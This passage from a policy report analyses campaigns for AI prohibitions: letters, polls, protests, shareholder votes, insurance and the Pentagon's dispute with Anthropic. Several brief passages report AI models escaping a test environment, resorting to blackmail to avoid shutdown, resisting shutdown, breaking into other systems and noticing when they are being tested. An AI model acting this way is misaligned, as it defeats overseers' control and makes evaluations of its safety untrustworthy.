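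There are also too many letters. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, have signed most of the important ones, and officials who have already received several warnings from Hinton learn little from the next. In August 2026, over 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published another letter asking for more spending on cyber defence, according to the German broadcaster DW.

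New signatories are more informative than repeat ones because they show officials that the worry has spread beyond the usual group. David Lie, a Toronto professor, told the Canadian news site BetaKit that the people who drafted the October letter had talked to people in both AI and computer security. Many of its signatories are security researchers, whose main concern is whether systems can keep intruders out or, in this case, keep an AI contained.

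### The polls published with the letters

Campaigners often publish a poll with an open letter, because signatories choose themselves while a poll's respondents are meant to represent the public. The wording of the poll's questions partly explains its impressive figures.

The Future of Life Institute released a poll with the Statement on Superintelligence. In it, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the existing path of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, used the 5% figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show this, because some of the other 95% may have been unsure or have wanted milder rules. The 64% figure supports his case better and is still a large majority.

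The Pro-Human poll asked 1,004 likely voters in March 2026 to choose between keeping humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, and fast, lightly regulated AI. Eighty per cent chose the first, 10% chose the second, and 10% were unsure. The campaign reports this as a margin of 8 to 1 for human control over speed. But few people would vote against humans being in charge, and the poll did not offer fast development with strong oversight, which is roughly what Guthrie and Lieu say they want. When asked more directly in the same poll, 69% favoured prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe.

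Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* cites a third poll, from September 2026, in which 68% backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. A single figure for the two policies does not show how many people would support each one alone.

Three polls with differently worded questions all found about two-thirds in favour of strong restrictions, which is fairly good evidence that the support is real and not a product of the wording. But campaigners selected all three polls, and the figures don't show how many people would change their vote over the issue, so ministers may be able to ignore the majority safely if those voters care more about prices.

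### Verdict

Campaigns have used expert letters, cross-party lists and mass sign-ons. The Global Call is the clearest expert letter. Its organisers want governments to forbid some uses and behaviours of AI, and they set a deadline. Political opponents signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which supports a conditional ban and targets the US government and AI companies. The pause letter was a mass sign-on in which tens of thousands of people asked AI labs to stop a specific kind of training.

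Others use the scientists' letter. Its signatories want cyber-capable models isolated at first, which comes close to a temporary ban on connecting them to the internet. But they present this as a cautious default and want standards that would allow the connection.

This report does not yet classify handing signatures to individual legislators as "used". Team Human collects postcodes to send each signature to the signer's own representative, and the Center for AI Safety has promised to deliver the signatures in Washington and Brussels in autumn 2026. One documented delivery, accompanied by the request for a slowdown and the conditional ban, would be enough to change that classification.

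## Names, frames and public protest

Somebody has to name the danger of a kind of AI before anyone can sign a letter against it. Keck and Sikkink treat this as framing, an idea they took from the sociologist David Snow and his colleagues. A frame is a description of the harm, who is to blame for it and what should be done.

The dispute over the Hugging Face break-in was partly about how to frame it. Both "security failure" and "loss of control" fit the events, but the first name puts the blame on careless engineers and the second on the race to build stronger agents.

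### Killer robots

"Killer robots" is probably the most complete frame in these campaigns. The harm is killing, the culprit is a machine that kills without a person's decision, and the remedy is in the coalition's full name, Stop Killer Robots. The name suits a drone that chooses its own target. It suits targeting software less well when an officer approves the software's recommendations too quickly to check them, because a human still gives the order, though this practice might kill as many people.

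Opponents of a ban can reply that the name "killer robots" comes from films, and that few people want to ban the automatic guns navies already use to shoot down incoming missiles. Diplomats avoid the argument by saying "lethal autonomous weapons systems", a term poorly suited to protest placards.

### Pause, ban and Team Human

Campaigners who call for a "pause" present the speed of AI development as the problem, rather than the technology or the people building it. The word sounds moderate because a pause is temporary, but PauseAI wants training to stop until developers can make the systems safe, which could take decades. Critics ask how long the pause would last and what would happen afterwards. Companies also use the word for voluntary halts that they can end when they like. The staff who signed Pacing the Frontier preferred the verb "pace".

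A "ban on superintelligence" would leave today's products alone, which makes it easier for people who like their chatbots to support. Opponents can object that superintelligence does not exist and ask how an inspector would recognise it. The campaigners also borrowed their central term from the companies, and by using it they accept that the companies might build superintelligence. This is awkward but hard to avoid, since a ban is only needed if superintelligence can be built.

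"Pro-human" and "Team Human" refer to a side rather than a specific harm, so anyone with a grievance about AI can join, whether it concerns jobs, art or extinction. The names exclude almost nobody, which is also their weakness. Marc Andreessen, who thinks AI will make people richer and healthier, could call himself pro-human without changing his mind. An official can agree with the name and do nothing, so Team Human has to state its demand for a slowdown separately.

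### Red lines for uses and for capabilities

"Red line" suggests a clear limit that nobody may cross. But the name leaves open whether the limit is on what people do with AI or on what a system can do, and the two need different enforcement. A regulator usually enforces a use ban after somebody has misused a system, but can test a system for a banned capability before the developer releases it.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, looked for both kinds of prohibition in existing rules. By "middle powers" they mean jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier AI but influence how others deploy and regulate it. Their twenty include the EU, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, the UK and the United Arab Emirates. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and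 regulators' websites, and extracted each relevant provision from the original text. They used AI tools to help, and outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

They found 127 prohibitions that bear on general-purpose AI, and sorted them by target:

| What the provision forbids | Number | Share that is binding law |
|---|---|---|
| A use of AI | 90 | About half |
| A capability of an AI system | 24 | About a fifth |
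| A harmful outcome, whatever the design or intent | 13 | Not given separately |

By these figures, the twenty jurisdictions have roughly 45 binding bans on uses and about five on capabilities. Most of the capability bans are in guidance from the Emirates, Australia and India. No prohibition sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect. The researchers found one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive hacking ability.

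Schwab and colleagues' counts exclude the US and China, where most frontier developers are based, and all defence and national security rules, so bans on autonomous weapons do not appear. The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately and warn against generalising from them. One author works at The Future Society, which co-manages the Global Call, and the gap they found supports the case for an international agreement. But they published their definitions and much of the underlying data, so readers can check their classifications.

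Schwab and colleagues contrast these laws with an international debate that is largely about capabilities, citing the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* as an example. The contrast is fair for the debate about extinction but less so for the call itself. Six of the call's ten sample red lines concern uses, and four concern behaviours. Two of those four would restrict only the release or deployment of a dangerous system. The other two, on self-replication and on systems that people cannot shut down, would forbid developing such systems, so a government could adopt the remaining eight without requiring any company to stop building anything.

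The mismatch creates a practical problem for campaigners, because a European minister asked for red lines can truthfully answer that the EU already has them. The AI Act bans practices such as scraping facial images to build recognition databases. The organisers of the Global Call cite the same bans as proof that red lines are feasible. This is a reasonable argument for red lines on uses, but it gives little support to a ban on dangerous capabilities, because there is no comparable body of law to copy.

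Campaigners who want lines on capabilities will therefore have to supply much of the detail themselves, including the threshold, the test and who runs it. Existing rules offer little help even on enforcement, since 56% of the prohibitions don't mention how to detect a breach. The rules on loss of control also have little in common. Under Emirati ethics guidance, AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales asks about limits on self-replication and a kill switch, India wants human approval for critical actions, and the EU's code of practice has developers commit not to proceed in some circumstances. Each could count as a red line on loss of control, but a system might breach one and comply with the rest.

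It probably makes sense for campaigns to ask different governments for different things. A middle power cannot license a laboratory in California, but it can ban particular uses of AI on its own territory or keep untested models off its market. Only the United States and China can directly stop most frontier developers from training a model.

### Türk and the spread of the phrase

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, took up the phrase "red lines" when he opened a session of the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September 2026. In the speech, which the UN published as *HRC63* (2026), he asked countries that host AI or belong to its supply chains "to come together around agreed red lines". He said he shared insiders' concern that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. He also joined calls to prohibit weapons that can kill without human involvement, after reports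 that autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians.

Türk came close to proposing a red line on behaviour, though he did not list the lines he wanted. In his view, an AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, is "too powerful". Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, notes that both examples have precedents. OpenAI's model escaped a closed test environment in July, and models from more than one company have resorted to something like blackmail in published evaluations. Türk gives the two examples equal weight, although blackmail in a staged test is weaker evidence than a real escape.

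He was more specific a week later. According to The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*, he wanted companies to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, until research had made it safe. He also asked governments to require reports of serious incidents and independent checks of what AI agents can do. The first request is in effect a conditional restriction on companies' AI development, and it is easier to act on than "red lines".

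Other UN experts apply the phrase "red lines" only to uses of AI. In a statement on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information site, Lyra Jakulevičienė of the working group on business and human rights wanted red lines on real-time facial recognition, mass surveillance and predictive policing. An official could support these red lines and still think that Türk's concerns about AI escaping were far-fetched.

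On Keck and Sikkink's scale, Türk's speech is a second-stage result, because a senior official of an international organisation changed what he says. It doesn't show that the Global Call persuaded him. Diplomats used "red line" long before anyone applied it to AI, and Türk could have been reacting to the summer's incidents. Mary Robinson, who once held his post, signed the call, but that at most hints at a connection. He also has no power to bind governments. Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026) reports that he won his second term in July against opposition from Moscow and Washington, so the United States, which has the most important AI companies, may be among the countries least inclined to listen to him.

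### Do the words change opinions?

"Killer robots" is the name that has been tested most directly. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed about 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons in 2013. She described the campaign to some as the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" and to others as a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons. The survey found no difference in support. If half the sample saw each name, it could have missed a gap of five percentage points, but probably not one of ten. Carpenter concludes that people fear the weapons themselves, and that campaigners are passing on a worry the public already had.

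She also found that the name does seem to affect media coverage. This could explain why campaigners keep it, since newspaper readers, unlike people taking a survey, hear about the weapons only if an editor runs the story.

The films that the name calls to mind may influence opinion more than the name does. In a survey experiment summarised on Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research, Kevin Young and Carpenter tested whether science fiction affects opinion about banning these weapons. People who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to the weapons. The films may have alarmed them, or people already uneasy about machines may enjoy such films.

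Polls that avoided the nickname "killer robots" still found majorities for a ban. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) includes a presentation by Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which commissioned the polls. In 2018, 61% of people across 28 countries opposed the use of fully autonomous weapons. The next year, 73% in ten EU countries wanted their government to work towards an international ban on "lethal autonomous weapons systems". The two polls used different questions in different countries, so comparing them doesn't show how wording affects support.

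National security may be a more effective frame for opponents of a ban. In American survey data reported in *Adopting AI* (2023), average support for autonomous weapons was 2.03, on a scale where higher numbers mean more support. It rose to 2.31 when the question concerned a situation of high importance to US national security. Support stayed low, but this modest rise is larger than any Carpenter found by changing the campaign's name.

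Researchers have also tested how people react to wording about AI in general. In one nationally representative online survey, participants read a text that presented AI as social progress, as a Pandora's box, as both or as neither. Some also saw a picture of virtual assistants, household robots or menacing film AIs. The text could change support for AI, but the pictures had an effect only when combined with a text. A campaign picture of a menacing robot may therefore achieve little without an accompanying argument.

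Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harm. In three experiments published in 2025, with 10,800 participants in total, people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence against the complaint as it applies to the public, but it does not show whether legislators, who have limited time, can attend to both.

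### Hunger strikes and marches

In early September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an activist who had protested with the group Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. He wanted the company to stop developing ever more powerful AI. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher who makes films, began another outside Google DeepMind's office in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. They asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies agreed to do the same.

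Trazzi stopped after about a week, Sheremet after 16 days and Reichstadter after about 30. Neither company agreed to what the strikers asked. In January 2026 an interviewer in Davos asked Hassabis a similar question, and he said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. The strike may have helped get people asking that question. But Hassabis had talked for years about slowing down and cooperating as AI approached human level, so he may have been repeating a view he already held.

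Hunger strikes usually work best against those responsible for keeping the striker alive. When suffragettes refused food in British prisons, ministers had to force-feed them, release them or let them die. A company has no such duty to a striker outside its office, so it can wait out the strike.

The strike shows conviction much better than a signature does. Trazzi and Sheremet also chose a sensible demand. A promise to stop if everyone else stops commits a company to nothing until its rivals agree, so refusing it is harder to explain than refusing to stop alone.

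Marches have drawn more people, with a wider range of complaints. On 28 February 2026 PauseAI and a group called Pull the Plug brought together a few hundred people, who walked through King's Cross in London, where OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have offices. Some were worried about extinction and others about low-quality AI content online. On 21 March nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco between the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Trazzi organised that march, which repeated the London strikers' demand and asked each chief executive to commit to a pause if the others did.

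None of the companies made the commitment in response. Turnout was small by the standards of the peace or climate movements and could hardly threaten a government. The marchers mainly showed on camera where the companies are and that some people object to what goes on inside. The San Francisco march was better suited to this because everyone on it asked the same people for the same thing.

### Videos and songs

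Campaigners can reach far more people through YouTube than on a street. Lindsay Nikole, Kyle Hill and the channel Species were among those who published videos for Team Human in October 2026 and asked viewers to sign its statement. Viewers hear the message from presenters they already know and chose to watch.

The Center for AI Safety also ran a songwriting contest with HiiiWAV, a creative technology incubator in Oakland, offering $25,000 in prizes. Finalists performed with the rapper E-40's band on the day Team Human launched. First prize went to "The Bluebirds" by Sasha Allen, a folk song about what people and the environment lose when machines make art. Second prize went to "Skin", about handing over more and more of one's life to AI. Only the third-place song, by Maya Love Coppola, was about creating something that people can no longer control.

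The judges, who included the centre's own safety experts, gave the top prize to a song about a loss that people can already feel. Such a song may well be the better way to reach listeners who have never thought about superintelligence, but they might come away wanting to protect musicians and have no opinion on a treaty. Bosko Kante, HiiiWAV's co-founder, said that the audience "understood exactly what's at stake", but that is an organiser's impression, and nobody seems to have asked the audience.

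The centre followed the contest with a private three-day retreat in Los Angeles for actors, creators, philanthropists and entertainment executives. Any influence the retreat has will show up in later films and programmes, and outsiders will find it hard to trace.

### Do alarming symbols cost credibility?

Critics of dramatic campaigning think it makes officials less likely to trust campaigners. Since the pause letter of 2023, developers have released many models stronger than GPT-4, and no catastrophe has followed. An official who remembers the letter may discount the next warning, and also a careful report on test failures because it comes from people who hold placards about extinction.

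The signers did not predict a catastrophe within the six months they asked for, so the record does not refute them. But the public is unlikely to remember exactly what they claimed, and the objection has some force against any campaign that attaches a date to its warnings. Campaigners can reduce the damage by tying their symbols to events that have happened. After July 2026, for example, a banner about an AI escaping its test environment referred to an event in the news.

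The other complaint, that warnings advertise the product, also applies to posters and slogans. "Superintelligence" is the label most open to it, because the companies chose the word. "Killer robots" is less of a problem, since few arms manufacturers would use the term in their marketing. Some of this publicity is unavoidable, because a campaign can hardly ask for a ban on something while maintaining that it is harmless.

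Campaigners can also divide the work, with creators and marchers attracting attention while researchers brief officials in plain language. Stop Killer Robots already does something like this when it reserves its nickname for the press and uses technical terms in the polls it commissions. The division is less secure for the AI campaigns because they endorse one another so freely. PauseAI's protesters and the Global Call's diplomats appear on the same list of signatories, so an opponent can use the protesters to discredit the diplomats.

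### Verdict

Campaigns have used naming, hunger strikes, marches and video appeals. Stop Killer Robots and PauseAI both use their names in appeals to governments that explicitly demand prohibition. Reichstadter asked Anthropic to stop its work, and the marchers in San Francisco asked three companies to agree to a conditional halt. The Team Human videos ask viewers to petition their own legislators for a slowdown and a conditional ban.

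This report classifies the songwriting contest as "used by others" because, although the Center for AI Safety supports red lines, the contest was an invitation to musicians to submit songs and included no request to any government or company. Performing the winning songs at a hearing, with a request for a ban, would change that classification.

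## Investors, insurers and large buyers

A campaign uses material leverage when it gets investors, insurers or large customers to press an AI developer, because they can take money away from the company. The people who marched between AI companies' offices in San Francisco could embarrass the companies but did not have this power.

Each of them has different means:

- An investor can vote against the board at the annual meeting, pay less for new shares, or sell.
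- A lender can attach conditions to a loan, and a company that lists its shares on a stock market has to publish the main risks to its business.
- An insurer can refuse to cover a risk, charge more for it, or insist on precautions.
- A buyer can write requirements into a contract or choose another supplier.

So far, almost all of the pressure from investors, insurers and large buyers has come from those who don't want any kind of AI prohibited. In the best-known case, a buyer pressed a company to loosen its limits.

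### Shareholder votes on AI

US shareholders with enough stock can put a proposal to the annual meeting. Most proposals are requests, so a board can lawfully ignore even one that wins a majority. Campaigners can use this tactic only at listed companies, which include Google DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, but not OpenAI or Anthropic while their shares are privately held.

The main AI proposals at four big listed companies won these shares of the vote. A dash means there was no vote or no figure is available.

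| Company | Request | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Report on the data used to train AI | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | — | 9.3% |
| Alphabet | Report on meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| Alphabet | Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI | — | 3.7% |
| Amazon | Report on meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | 20.1% | 18.4% |
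| Meta | Report on the data used to train AI | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| Meta | Report on meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | — | 6.9% |
| Meta | Data protection assessment of its chatbots | — | 6.6% |
| Microsoft | Report on customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services | 26.3% | — |
| Microsoft | Report on the data used to train AI | 13.4% | — |
| Microsoft | Report on censorship by generative AI | 0.7% | — |

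Most of the figures for the first three companies come from *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. It reports that average support for AI proposals at those companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026.

The proposals come from groups with very different politics. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, filed the training-data proposals at Alphabet and Meta. Trillium Asset Management, which invests on environmental and social principles, led the climate proposal at Alphabet. Its director of shareholder advocacy told Insurance Journal (2026) that the companies "risk undermining their climate commitments" in the AI race. Because they appeal to the companies' own commitments, the climate proposals are partly accountability politics. All three companies answered that they already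 disclose enough.

The Microsoft proposal on customers' misuse is the closest of these to a red line on uses. Its filers asked for a report on whether the company's checks prevent customers from using its products to violate human rights, according to *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*, an entry in the database of PRI, a UN-backed investor network. But Microsoft could have published such a report without refusing any customer. The proposal followed a summer of protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft technology, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site.

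None of the ten shareholder proposals on Alphabet's 2026 ballot, the ten on Meta's or the six on Microsoft's in December 2025 was a request for the company to stop developing or selling a kind of AI. Shareholders who want a vote have good reason to request reports instead, because Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules let a company leave out proposals that interfere with its ordinary business, and a company could easily use those rules to exclude a request to halt a training run.

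Companies can also exclude shareholder proposals more freely than before. SEC staff used to tell companies whether they could leave a proposal out, but largely stopped doing so for the 2026 season. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals, and the staff agreed on only five. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none of them reached a vote. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that submissions across the market fell from 951 to about 789, and that only about 7% of the proposals voted on won a majority.

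### The arithmetic of a founder's shares

At Meta, no proposal can pass if Mark Zuckerberg votes against it. Meta has Class A shares, with one vote each, and Class B shares, with ten. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document it sends to shareholders before the annual meeting, gives the numbers for 1 April 2026:

- **All votes:** 2,196,045,588 Class A shares, plus 10 × 342,377,716 Class B shares, make 5,619,822,748 votes.
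- **Zuckerberg's votes:** 639,347 Class A shares, plus 10 × 341,823,978 Class B shares, make 3,418,879,127 votes, or 60.8%.
- **Everyone else's votes:** the remaining 2,200,943,621, or 39.2%.

Mark Zuckerberg controls 60.8% of the votes at Meta, so a proposal he opposes can get at most 39.2%, even if every other shareholder votes for it. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder needs to own only one-eleventh of the company, about 9%, to control half the votes. Zuckerberg owns about 13%, according to Railpen's *Pre-Declaration* (2026), in which the British pension investor announced its votes before the meeting.

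The ceiling is lower in practice because some shareholders do not vote and brokers cannot vote on such proposals without their clients' instructions. Based on the totals in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the highest possible result at the May meeting was about 31%. A proposal to give every share one vote got 26.5%, which was 85% of the votes that Zuckerberg did not control.

The AI proposals did much worse among the same shareholders. According to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*, the training data proposal would have won 32.9% without Zuckerberg's votes, and the chatbot proposal 21.3%. At Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold 52.7% of the votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that the training data proposal would have won 37.6% without the ten-vote shares, assuming every holder of those shares sided with the board. The founders have enough votes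 to defeat these proposals, but most other investors opposed them too.

Founders' shares also make it harder to resubmit a proposal. Under thresholds that the SEC adopted in 2020, a company may exclude a proposal that won less than 5% of the vote the first time, less than 15% after two votes, or less than 25% after three or more. At Meta, 15% of the total vote is nearly half of the votes the founder doesn't hold. According to the analysis of Alphabet's meeting, the training data proposal is expected to qualify for 2027, but it has now had at least two votes and is still below 15%, so Alphabet and Meta could probably both exclude it.

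Alphabet set up a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and cited it when opposing the proposal about AI oversight. The analysis credits the proposal with prompting Alphabet to create the committee, but this is doubtful because the committee existed about eight months before the vote and may be older than the proposal.

### Withholding money

Selling shares does little direct harm to a company, because the seller's money comes from another investor. But if many investors sell, the share price falls, and it costs the company more to raise money and to pay staff in shares. Refusing to buy new shares is more direct, but the leading developers have had no trouble finding other buyers. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it.

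Future needs are larger. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power total roughly $800 billion, according to the same analysis. OpenAI may spend over $100 billion more than it earns by 2029, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026). In early November 2026 it reportedly secured about $11 billion of new funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after aiming for at least $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion. Investors can evidently make a developer accept less, though their concern may have been profits rather than safety.

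Lenders could have more influence, because breaking the terms of a loan can put a borrower in default. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns that slower growth could increase its risk of defaulting under its financing agreements. But such terms protect repayment, and a lender would normally have no reason to care how fast a borrower trains new models.

Large pension and index funds have a better reason to care because they own shares across the whole economy, so a catastrophe caused by one AI company would damage the rest of their holdings. But they have also gained a great deal from AI shares, and their votes so far suggest that they leave such matters to boards.

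### What a listing makes a company disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed to list their shares, but only Anthropic's filing is public. They announced within about a week of each other in June 2026 that they had sent confidential drafts to the SEC. Anthropic published its registration statement (S-1) on 26 October and plans to trade on Nasdaq under the ticker "ANT".

Anthropic gives 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risks. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and listed in June, used 38. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models could "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company also tells investors that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate, and that its models might improve too quickly for it to evaluate them.

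Anthropic made an admission more useful to a campaign in an earlier draft seen by Reuters. It said that models can sometimes tell they are being tested, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the company described safety work as resource-intensive but did not say how much it spends on it.

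This language is limited evidence for campaigners, because much of it is a legal precaution. Companies list every risk they can think of because investors can sue over dangers that a filing left out. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, thinks Anthropic played the danger down. He notes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats aligning AI with human wishes as a mostly routine problem. Like the official assessments, the filing contains no call for a ban.

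The law behind these disclosures protects investors, who may have a claim if they lose money because a company hid a danger, but not if they only fear for humanity. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that in the same filing, Anthropic lists "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses" among the risks to its business. A prohibition would be such a response, so investors who take the warning seriously have a reason to oppose one.

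Buyers of Anthropic's shares will probably have little say over its conduct. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, as long as enough of them stay. He also reads the filing as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. Anthropic went a little beyond that position in late November, when it announced a delay to its next model.

OpenAI's list of risks remains private. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it was focusing on safety concerns about more capable systems. The delay also postpones when OpenAI must describe those concerns to investors, since a company must publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. Securities law requires disclosure from both companies, and no prohibition campaign seems to have asked for it.

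### Insurers and AI exclusions

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that three insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liability for AI. In policies covering directors' decisions and professional mistakes, Berkley's wording would exclude claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG told regulators that it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

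Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US insurance industry, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers can add them to general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury, damaged property and harms such as defamation. One version removes cover for all these claims when generative AI caused the harm, and another removes it only for defamation and similar claims. The exclusions are optional, so their publication doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover.

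These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. A shop whose policy no longer covers its chatbot's mistakes may drop the chatbot or ask the developer to promise compensation, which puts pressure on developers to reduce everyday errors. The insurers introduced the exclusions to protect themselves from claims they could not price, and no prohibition campaign appears to have asked for them.

Insurance puts much less pressure on a developer to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a developer has $300 million of cover, and each year there is a one in a thousand chance that its models will cause $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the insurer would pay at most $300 million, so its expected cost is $300,000 a year, and the premium need only reflect that. The developer's shareholders can lose only what they invested, so other people would bear most of the remaining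 loss. If a catastrophe killed everyone, the insurer would pay nothing, because nobody would be left to claim.

An insurer that excludes the risk has even less reason to pay for inspections, because it would not have to cover the losses. According to CBS News, Anthropic concedes in its S-1 that it may not be able to insure itself adequately, but it is still developing new models.

Governments can make insurance a condition of operating. US nuclear plants must carry liability insurance and share the cost of a large accident at any plant, although the law caps what they owe. If a similar rule applied to frontier AI and no insurer would sell the cover, it would work much like a ban. Campaigners can also approach insurers directly. Insure Our Future, a climate campaign, presses insurers to stop covering new coal, oil and gas projects, and many insurers have restricted their cover for coal.

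### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used its buying power against Anthropic's bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In July 2025 the department had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts permit any lawful use.

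The two sides disagreed about who should decide how the military used Anthropic's models. The department said that it did not intend to break the law and that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that fire without a person's decision, and that the law had not caught up with what AI surveillance could do. Both positions are reasonable, because most suppliers do not tell an army how to use their products, but few understand their products' failures as poorly as AI developers do.

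In late February Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline of the 27th. He threatened to end the contract and to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. He also threatened to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry. Amodei refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said the agreement respected similar limits, but it accepted the phrase about lawful use.

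Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law.

The contract itself gave little leverage. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, so the entire $200 million would have been about 1.2% of that. The designation was a stronger threat because it could drive away other companies that work for the military.

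Anthropic kept its limits despite the pressure, but the department largely got what it wanted from other suppliers. This is a fairly good argument for legal red lines, because one company's refusal moves the work to a rival, while a law would bind every supplier.

No prohibition campaign asked the department to do any of this, and its aim was the opposite of theirs.

### Public purchasing rules

Governments could instead buy only from developers that prove their systems are safe. Existing rules do only a small part of this. In December 2025 the White House budget office told US agencies to ask suppliers of language models for documents such as a summary of the model's capabilities and limits and a policy on acceptable use. It did this to enforce an order that federal AI should be truthful and politically neutral, and a supplier can comply without providing any evidence about loss of control.

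The European Commission publishes model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI. The version for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, requires suppliers to manage risks, test the product and keep records. The clauses are voluntary and concern the product's use in a particular public service.

An agency that buys a chatbot can ask for test results on that chatbot, but the models that broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026 were in testing, and some were not yet on sale. To address such cases, a purchasing rule would have to cover how a developer trains and tests all its models, including those the agency never buys. No prohibition campaign appears to have made such a rule one of its main demands.

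### Boycotts

QuitGPT, a campaign that began in early 2026, asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Its organisers objected at first to a $25 million donation from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump political group, and to US immigration authorities' use of OpenAI's technology. The campaign grew quickly after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Sensor Tower, a market research firm, estimated that removals of the ChatGPT app in the US rose by 295% in a day, and Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

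Within days OpenAI added wording to the agreement that ruled out deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The boycott may have contributed, but some OpenAI staff had also objected. The organisers claimed that over 1.5 million people had taken part, which would be less than 0.2% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users, though paying customers matter more to the company than other users.

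QuitGPT protested one company's politics and contracts, and it did not ask any government to prohibit a kind of AI. Its effect shows a difficulty for campaigns that do, because customers who left OpenAI went largely to a competitor that is also trying to build more powerful models. A boycott can punish one company for crossing a line that another respects, but it does very little to slow an industry in which all the leading companies are doing what the campaign opposes.

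A campaign for divestment would have the same weakness as long as other investors are keen to buy. It might still work as symbolic politics if a university or church announced that it would not own shares in companies trying to build superintelligence.

### Verdict

| Form of leverage | Who has applied it | Did a prohibition campaign ask for it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder proposals on AI | Ethical investors, pension funds, conservative groups | No case found | Used by others |
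| Shareholder proposal for a prohibition | Nobody on the ballots searched | No case found | Untried |
| Disclosure through a listing | Securities regulators | No case found | Used by others |
| Insurance exclusions | Insurers | No case found | Used by others |
| Contract terms | US Department of Defense, against a company's limits | No | Used by others |
| Consumer boycott | QuitGPT | No case found | Used by others |

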